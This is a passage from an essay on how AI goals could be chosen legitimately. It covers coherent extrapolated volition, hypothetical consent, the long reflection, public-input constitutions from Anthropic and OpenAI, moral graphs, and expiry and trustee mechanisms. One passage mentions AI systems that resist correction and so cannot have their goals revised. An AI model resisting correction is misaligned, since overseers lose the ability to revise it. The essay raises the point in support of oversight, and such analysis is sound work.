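Extrapolation has to start from the person's current self. A machine can't work out what Fred would mean by wisdom if he were already wise, because it would first need to know what wisdom was. Instead, it can estimate what he would mean by it if he knew more, then repeat the process for that better-informed Fred. Yudkowsky compares this to climbing a mountain "from the foothills of your current self".

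Extrapolation may therefore preserve the preferences it starts from. The woman in the village who gave up wanting a job already knows that such jobs exist, and thinking faster won't revive her interest. Making her more like the person she wishes she were won't either, if she doesn't wish she were more ambitious. Modelling her among women who do have jobs might change her mind, but it might also change the mind of her neighbour, who tried a job and preferred to stay at home. Extrapolation may also fail to remove whatever preferences natural selection left in everybody.

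In 1800, CEV would still have done much better than a survey. It would have included enslaved people, since it extrapolates the preferences of everyone alive, and it would have removed the false beliefs about Africans that slavery's defenders relied on. Nobody can be sure that correcting those beliefs would have changed the slaveholders' minds.

CEV also starts only with living people. Arbital gives partly political reasons for this. Dead people and animals can't protest or withdraw their support, and living people can later choose to protect them. Young children and tribes that have never heard of AI can't protest effectively either, but Arbital would include them, partly because they will be present in the future that the machine shapes. That reason also applies to people born in 2100, but the proposal leaves them out.

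A defender of extrapolating only from living people can point out that nobody yet knows who future people will be, so the machine has no minds of theirs to extrapolate, and that well-informed living people would probably care about them. This may be true, but James Mill used a similar argument to deny women the vote, claiming that the interests of almost all women were included in those of their fathers or husbands. A commenter on Arbital's article listed several other possible starting groups, including one that gives weight to future generations, and doubted that any was the obvious choice.

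### When wishes don't converge, and when they do

In Arbital's examples, an AI guided by coherent extrapolated volition should prevent a machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object to that. It should not intervene over pizza toppings, because people would go on disagreeing about them. A design that yielded no agreement even about the paperclips would probably be faulty.

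Many important questions fall in between, such as how many people there should be or how far to protect wild animals. Yudkowsky expects more agreement than one might think, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes or on impulses that people would rather not have. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up.

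But people can also agree on something terrible if the victims have no vote. In 2004, Yudkowsky considered a world in which 80% of extrapolated people would allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to exclude it in advance, because a designer who adjusts the procedure to get the right answer might as well write in the answer.

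Arbital's version adds a vote by the project's contributors. The machine extrapolates everyone's wishes, then those of the contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and lets the extrapolated contributors accept or reject the first result. If they reject it, the machine tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard others if they had the power. The same group votes on the new result, and if they reject that too, the machine shuts down. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it gives the people who built and funded the machine a veto that nobody else has. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that programmers don't deserve a bigger vote.

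Yudkowsky added a note in 2023 about another way for a small group to take control. He credits it to Thomas Cederborg. In some versions of Bostrom's parliament, if the members can't reach a deal, a randomly chosen member decides everything. Suppose that 99% of members would create a future worth +1 to the others, while 1% sincerely want to create a hell worth −100 to them. For the majority, the expected value of failing to agree is:

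(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

Everyone else would be better off with a future worth nothing than with no deal, so the 1% could demand nearly everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, perhaps including himself, wasn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV. He added that it "probably wasn't a good move" for unenhanced humans to try.

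Yudkowsky still treats CEV as an ideal. The Arbital article on CEV presents it as what a superintelligent machine should do if its builders already know how to give it very complicated goals. For a first machine, the article recommends a much more limited system that carries out particular tasks under direction. It also accepts that even terms like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden.

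### Who chooses the conditions

The conditions used to idealise preferences are not neutral. One person might learn more about slaughterhouses from a table of figures and another from an hour of film. Brandt's theory favours the film because it requires vivid exposure, but someone could reasonably worry that vivid images distort judgement. The wish to be a better person isn't neutral either, since some people wish they were more devout and others wish they felt less guilt about getting ahead.

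A designer who picks the conditions is in much the same position as one who picks a privileged version of Bob to score the recommender. Yudkowsky admits that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. His main reply is that the procedure can correct itself by using people's extrapolated wishes to replace a bad definition with a better one. But he also allows that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. His response is "okay. Whatever", as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. That may be a sensible attitude to the outcome, but it doesn't explain why these designers should choose which of the nice places humanity gets.

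Designers could look at the result before letting the machine act on it, or appoint what Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, who sees the outcome and can only say yes or no. Yudkowsky warns that if nobody looks, an error in the design may go unnoticed until it is too late. But he also warns that a judge from 1800 who was shown the America of 2000 might have been so horrified by interracial marriage that he said no. Yudkowsky would let designers try up to three procedures. He counts this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the logarithm of 3 to base 2), which doesn't include the influence they had in choosing which three to try.

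### When the machine can change the people it predicts

"What people would want" becomes harder to define once an AI system can change what they want, as the recommender could with Bob. One response is to use people's values from before the system influenced them, but upbringing shapes everyone's values too. A designer could choose the values people had just before the first superintelligent machine, which would at least be well documented. But those people would have little experience of later possibilities, such as redesigning children's emotions, so their opinions might soon be a poor guide. A designer could also ask what people would have valued in a world without AI, but people who had managed to ban AI would probably be unusually cautious, and their other values might differ too.

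CEV avoids part of the problem because it asks what people would conclude after certain kinds of learning, not what they will believe in a thousand years. But modelling people who have "grown up farther together" still means predicting how a whole society's ideas would develop, and small errors tend to grow. If the error doubled every ten years, 1% would become 128% after seventy. If the imagined society had AI systems of its own, the machine would also have to predict their discoveries, and it couldn't predict them much faster than those systems could make them.

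At best, CEV could produce a range of possible societies with different values, and it would then need some way to vote among them or average them. A designer could keep the range narrow by penalising values that moved too far from today's, but this would give today's values a permanent advantage. Yudkowsky noticed a related circularity in 2004. CEV's output depends on what people will value in the future, but that output is also one of the main forces shaping that future. He was still working out how to prevent an infinite regress.

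### Hypothetical consent and the long reflection

Even if a machine correctly predicted that humanity would endorse some goal after enough reflection, nobody would have endorsed it yet. Murphy compares this to Ronald Dworkin's objection to theories that justify political principles by what people would agree to in an imagined situation. Such an agreement doesn't bind people the way an actual one can. Rosati similarly denies that a fully informed self has authority over the actual person, whose ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with her present motives. Beaulieu (1997) replies that these ideals are among her motives, so the informed self would take them into account. This makes the informed self's advice more likely to suit her, but she could still reasonably insist on hearing it and deciding for herself.

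Yudkowsky accepts that between human beings, if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. He thinks machines are different, partly because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for others' own good. A machine might avoid both faults, but even if it were right about Fred's wishes, it still wouldn't have his permission.

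He also writes that CEV has no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to agree with it. He would prefer it to provide "emergency first aid" and then let people grow up and vote directly. CEV would then be acting much like the doctor who sets an unconscious stranger's leg. That role might justify a machine in preventing extinction, but not in deciding how large the population should be.

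Some philosophers think actual people should do the reflecting. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of destroying itself and then begin a long reflection, in which people spend as long as they need, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future is best before they do anything irreversible. MacAskill has defended the same idea. The delay would matter little if the future is long, since a century is only 0.01% of a million years. People born during the reflection could also take part, which extrapolating from people alive today does not allow.

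The long reflection would not be neutral. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that stopping anyone from taking irreversible steps would require a very powerful world authority, which might be reluctant to give up its power. People would also have to agree on which steps were irreversible, and waiting would harm people who are badly off more than others.

It wouldn't remove the problem of order either. Real people also hear arguments in a particular order, and Leila can't start her life over to hear them in a different one. But different communities could begin with different questions, then compare their conclusions and argue about why they differ. They would have much less to compare if they had all learned from the same AI assistant.

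## AI principles written with the public

A long reflection could take centuries, but developers have to give AI systems instructions now. One way to choose those instructions is to ask living people to agree on principles, instead of inferring what they want from ratings or predicting what they would want if they were wiser. This approach also lets people withdraw their agreement later.

Iason Gabriel's case for principles that result from fair processes goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). As *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) summarises it, developers should look for principles that "are widely held to be fair", using a process that gives no one an arbitrary advantage, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Democracies already work somewhat like this. Someone who votes against a tax usually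 still pays it, because she had the same say as everyone else and can campaign for its repeal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the critics of preferentism, propose a contractualist version, in which norms get their authority from the agreement of the people they affect. An AI system would follow the norms of its social role, and everyone with a stake in that role would help negotiate them. A pharmacist, for example, follows rules on doses and privacy that doctors, patients and regulators have worked out over many years, rather than adding up her customers' preferences. Customers with very different ideas of a good life can all rely on her.

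A role also limits what its holder may decide. A pharmacist has no authority to decide how many people there should be in 2200, and an AI system doing her job wouldn't either. The proposal is harder to apply to a general assistant, because almost everyone has a stake in how it behaves and they can't all negotiate. A designer who works out what they would agree to is relying on hypothetical consent, as CEV does. Real negotiation is also flawed, because people with poor alternatives tend to accept poor terms.

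### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). They then trained a model on the resulting rules using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges responses against written principles.

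A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them on race. Because pilots had produced poor data, the researchers excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends. They thought this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the same figure suggests the filter could have excluded up to two in five adults, who will also have to live with AI systems.

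Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Each person had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on about 30 statements before adding any. The researchers supplied 21 to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127, but only 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution can't give a chatbot the means to report anything. That is true, but citizens might want to decide questions like whether AI systems should report their users to the police.

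The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so the average person voted on roughly one in seven of the remaining statements. Software then sorted people into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The multiplication is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose group A has 800 people and group B has 200.

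| Invented statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with A, disputed in B | 100% | 60% | 92% | 0.60 |
| Fairly popular with both | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Opposed only by a 5% minority spread across both | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |

In the actual trial, the cutoff was 0.723, so the statement with 86% support would have become a principle and the one with 92% would not. But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. If everyone in the 5% minority used a wheelchair and the statement was about wheelchairs, their unanimous opposition would hardly have lowered its score.

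The researchers kept the 95 highest-scoring public statements to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, because training was more likely to work with a constitution of similar length. Chance probably determined whether some statements near the cutoff were included. With about 139 votes per statement, split equally between two groups, an agreement rate of 85% in either group has a margin of error of around 8 percentage points.

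Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several people merged the statements independently, then settled their differences by discussion. Like the Borda count that a reward model applies implicitly, this procedure favours broadly acceptable answers. But participants knew that they were choosing rules, and Huang and colleagues published the votes and the formula so that others could check them.

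### How the trained model differed

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the human feedback used to make both models helpful, so the public influenced only part of the training. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability.

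When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model seems to have refused questions of political opinion more often, so its answers resembled those of every American political group slightly less than the other model's did. The cross-section of Americans who helped write its constitution did not get a model that answered like them, probably because they had asked for an impartial one.

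People who compared the models in conversation found little difference in helpfulness. The models' harm scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to choosing one model over the other about 53% of the time. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

A more serious gap is that Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. They also did not specify how the model should resolve conflicts between principles. Large majorities of participants may agree that a chatbot should be honest and that it should be kind, but it also needs a way to rank the two when a man asks whether his late wife suffered.

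In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the trial, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole for its products.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and the last word

Two years later, OpenAI, which publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, ran a more international exercise. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All the participants could read English.

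OpenAI showed each participant 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible replies to each, and asked them to rank the replies and explain why. Participants did not read the Spec. For comparison, OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies by applying the Spec's rules. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

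The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of public support than it may look. The Spec is vague in places, so the model had to interpret it, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's interpretations. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns and tested whether new wording would bring the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided on the proposals.

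According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old wording of one rule allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party, and still bans manipulating people through their individual characteristics. This clarified the rule more than it changed it. OpenAI did not adopt two larger changes, each requested by many participants, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports. It refused to let chatbots write political messages tailored to particular people because of the risk of mass political targeting, and it postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more work on safeguards.

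OpenAI's caution about tailored messages seems justified, given how easily AI systems changed people's opinions in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A participant judging one message to one voter has no reason to think about ten million such messages. But OpenAI chose to ask about single replies, then set aside some answers because participants had not considered the wider effects. It could have explained the risk to the same participants and asked them again. It also did not show them the final proposals, and it lists this as a limitation of the study.

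The NOAA panel wanted survey results to start an argument in court. OpenAI's results also led to an argument, but it took place inside the company whose rules were in question.

### The constitution of 2026

Anthropic's own staff wrote the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Unlike the list of principles used in the trial, it is a long document in which Anthropic mostly explains its reasons. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic writes that parts of the constitution will probably look mistaken in hindsight and that it intends to revise them. It also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems.

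That request matters for legitimacy, because nobody can revise the goals of a system that resists correction. OpenAI has made a similar commitment to revision. It calls the Model Spec "an evolving document" and says it has a process for changing individual parts. Both companies have therefore avoided the worst feature of a permanent goal, which is that it can't be revised. But each company decides when to revise its document and whose advice to take, and a user who thinks a rule is wrong can complain but can't force a vote.

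### A map of wiser values

People who vote for the same principle may also agree less than their votes suggest. Many of PRISM's participants asked for truthfulness, but they meant different things by it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman designed a procedure to find out what people mean. OpenAI funded the procedure's first run, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*.

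The researchers recruited 500 people who matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and someone who wants to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what a good reply should take into account. If a participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about a choice they had made or a person they admired.

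The interview produced a values card, which lists what someone pays attention to when acting on a value. One card about honesty lists doubts about one's own methods and the limits of one's knowledge. Another lists ways to phrase things so that the listener won't misunderstand. Two people who say they value honesty can compare their cards to see whether they mean the same thing.

Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a character moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

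The researchers used PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, to find the wisest values. A value gets more credit for being judged wiser than a highly ranked value than for being judged wiser than a low-ranked one. Suppose participants think that B is wiser than A, and that C is wiser than B. B and C have each beaten one rival, but with PageRank's usual settings C gets about 47% of the total score, B 34% and A 18%. In the abortion case, a value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose towards the top under PageRank, but slipped slightly when the researchers only counted votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can identify relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance.

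Most participants liked the process, which typically took 15 minutes. In the final survey, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not the one others judged wisest. Gabriel's argument depends on people being able to accept a result when they lose, and the second figure suggests that they can.

Some of the agreement may come from GPT-4, which was instructed to make each change of values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have said yes only because the story was well told. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. A good check would be to give half of the participants a story in which the character changes in the opposite direction. If most of them also thought that character had become wiser, the arrow would be very weak evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

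The interview also shifts the topic from rules for everyone to a person's own choices. Someone who says that abortion is murder is making a claim about what everyone is forbidden to do. After several questions about his own choices, he may end up with a card about helping a frightened girl find wise people to talk to. He and someone who thinks abortion should be legal may both sincerely endorse that card, but they still disagree about abortion. The moral graph might be a good guide for a chatbot replying to the girl, but it would be much less useful for writing a law, or for setting a goal that commits later people to one side.

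### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Gabriel, 2025) develops the same idea for institutions as well as AI systems. It argues that a company's or a market's goals can distort what people want even if each AI system does exactly what its operator intends. For example, a user wants close friendships, but the platform measures daily visits and its investors measure quarterly revenue.

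They call their solution thick models of value. Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it, whereas calling it bad only condemns it. A thick model records what someone values, why they value it, and how it connects to other values. A ranking that puts career above friends looks the same whether it reflects ambition or pressure from relatives. A thick model is meant to record that difference, and a developer would need this information to tell the resigned woman in the village from the contented one.

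Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but doesn't determine what anyone says. The comparison slightly understates the model's role, because they also want it to separate legitimate values from addictions, fads and other impulses. To draw that line, they appeal to what most people would recognise as a value. This test could admit harmful values, since most slaveholders in 1800 would have recognised keeping order among the people they enslaved as a duty. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

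### Principles from written reasons

Interviewing everyone takes time, so other researchers have tried to extract principles from reasons people have already written down. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows why the reasons matter with the prompt "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase this in English, and a longer one politely asks what the two words mean. An annotator preferred the longer reply. Someone who saw only that choice might conclude that she likes detail, but she wrote that the other reply sounded snarky and dismissive.

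The method takes principles for particular situations from annotators' explanations in a dataset called HelpSteer2, and general principles from what PRISM's participants wrote about how AI systems should behave. The PRISM answers help to cover safety, which annotators rarely mention when they compare ordinary replies because the models they are judging seldom say anything dangerous.

A language model rewrites each reason as one or more principles, and software groups similar ones. For the PRISM answers, the grouping is designed to give each body of opinion groups in proportion to its size. The language model summarises each group, and the method keeps the highest-scoring summaries. Bell and colleagues compared the resulting constitution with one inferred from choices alone. People strongly preferred the constitution based on reasons, both for their own use and for governing AI systems generally,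 and found it more coherent and more morally grounded. Models trained on the two constitutions performed much the same on standard tests, although the model trained on the reason-based one emphasised ethics and safety more.

The method's scoring step may undo some of the care taken over minorities, because it scores general principles by how close they are to the centre of all the others, as a rough stand-in for consensus. An unusual principle could therefore survive the grouping and still be rejected at the end. Also, people who answered a survey have not agreed to the constitution that a language model later made from their answers.

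Participants in the Model Spec study also rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. OpenAI's researchers published about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 prompts, in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the reply to explain the Islamic background. The full dataset includes both criteria, but a shorter version, which keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, includes neither.

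To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, versus 50% by chance. No scoring system could have reached 100%, because the raters disagreed with one another.

In the full version, each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. Participants saw six ready-made criteria for each prompt, but only the participant who wrote a new criterion rated it. The ready-made criteria therefore counted for more than participants' own criteria with the same average rating.

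### Who sets the agenda

That weighting is a small example of a more general problem, which is that the public can vote while the company decides almost everything about what they vote on. In these exercises, researchers chose the opening statements, the prompts, the moderation rules and the length of the constitution. When OpenAI funded new methods of public input, a committee of its staff and outside experts chose the ten winning teams from nearly 1,000 applications.

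*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists decisions the public could take part in when an AI system is built, including what data to collect, how to label it, what the system should optimise, and whether to build it at all. Anthropic and OpenAI asked people only how a chatbot should behave once it existed. Someone who thinks no AI system should give advice on abortion had no good way to say so in a study that asked which advice is wisest.

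A company could reasonably reply that most people don't want to spend an evening on training data, and that someone has to write the first draft. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that civil society groups or regulators could represent the public on technical questions. That would help, as long as people outside the company choose the representatives.

A good sample of 1,000 people is large enough to estimate a country's opinion to within about 3 percentage points, but nobody authorised those 1,000 people to decide for everyone else. Citizens' assemblies face the same objection, and some have a good answer to it. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. The recommendation went to parliament, and in 2018 the electorate voted to accept it in a referendum. The assembly's work was useful because its members had time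 to think, but the authority for the change came from the referendum.

AI companies have so far adopted only the first half of this model, asking the public for proposals. If a government or an independent body had to accept or reject those proposals and publish its reasons, a company could no longer quietly choose the ones it liked. But no such body has an obvious claim to speak for everyone when a system is used around the world, and consulting only Americans would not give Anthropic authority over users in Kenya.

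### When a fair vote gives a bad result

In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections. They followed the rules, and each man had one vote. The procedure was unfair because it excluded women, but judging it that way requires a prior view about who ought to take part. A vote can't supply that view, because holding one requires first deciding who votes.

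Swiss men voted in 1971 to give women the federal vote, twelve years after refusing it. They changed their decision partly because women could organise, argue and embarrass the men who had refused them. Animals and people who haven't been born can't do any of that, so a procedure that relies on complaints to correct its mistakes gives them little protection.

One remedy is to prevent any single vote from changing certain rules, as Kazeev and Phan would do with honesty and lawfulness. The best candidates are the rules that a fair procedure itself needs, such as free discussion, equal votes and accurate information about what AI systems are doing. Later agreement would be worth little without these, and people can see that without accepting a complete theory of the good. These rules would not guarantee good results, because a well-informed and perfectly equal public might still decide that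 the suffering of farm animals doesn't matter.

### Expiry dates and trustees

Revision is only a partial remedy if the people who want to keep a rule can block any change, a point Jefferson made against Madison. The outcome can depend on whether the rule continues or expires by default. Suppose 60% of people want to end a rule for AI systems. The rule stays if repeal requires two thirds of the vote, but it lapses after five years if keeping it requires a majority to renew it.

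When a goal expired, the system could avoid the chaos Madison worried about by falling back on narrow tasks that people request and supervise, instead of shutting down or carrying on as before. Developers would have to build and test that fallback in advance. Expiry suits goals better than safeguards. It would be dangerous for the rules that protect free discussion, since a frightened public might let them lapse.

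Revision and expiry are of little use if voters approve of an AI system's principles because the system taught them to. Having several systems with different principles would help, because people who grew up with different assistants could compare their views. Keeping copies of earlier models would also help, because voters could see how the principles had changed.

Some governments have appointed people to speak for future generations. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but can't overrule them. Israel created a similar post in its parliament in 2001 and left it vacant after the first commissioner's term ended. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to discuss local plans as if they were living in 2060, and these residents favoured longer-term projects than those who spoke as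 themselves did.

A trustee for the people of 2100 can predict their basic needs much better than their values. They did not choose her and can't dismiss her, so she has a weak claim to set goals for them. She has a stronger claim to delay decisions they could not reverse, because delay leaves the choice to them.

An AI company could give such a trustee the power to suspend changes to its constitution until an outside body has reviewed them. It could also have every goal expire on a set date unless the people living under that goal at the time agree to renew it. Such a goal might guide AI systems for a century, but only if each generation renewed it.
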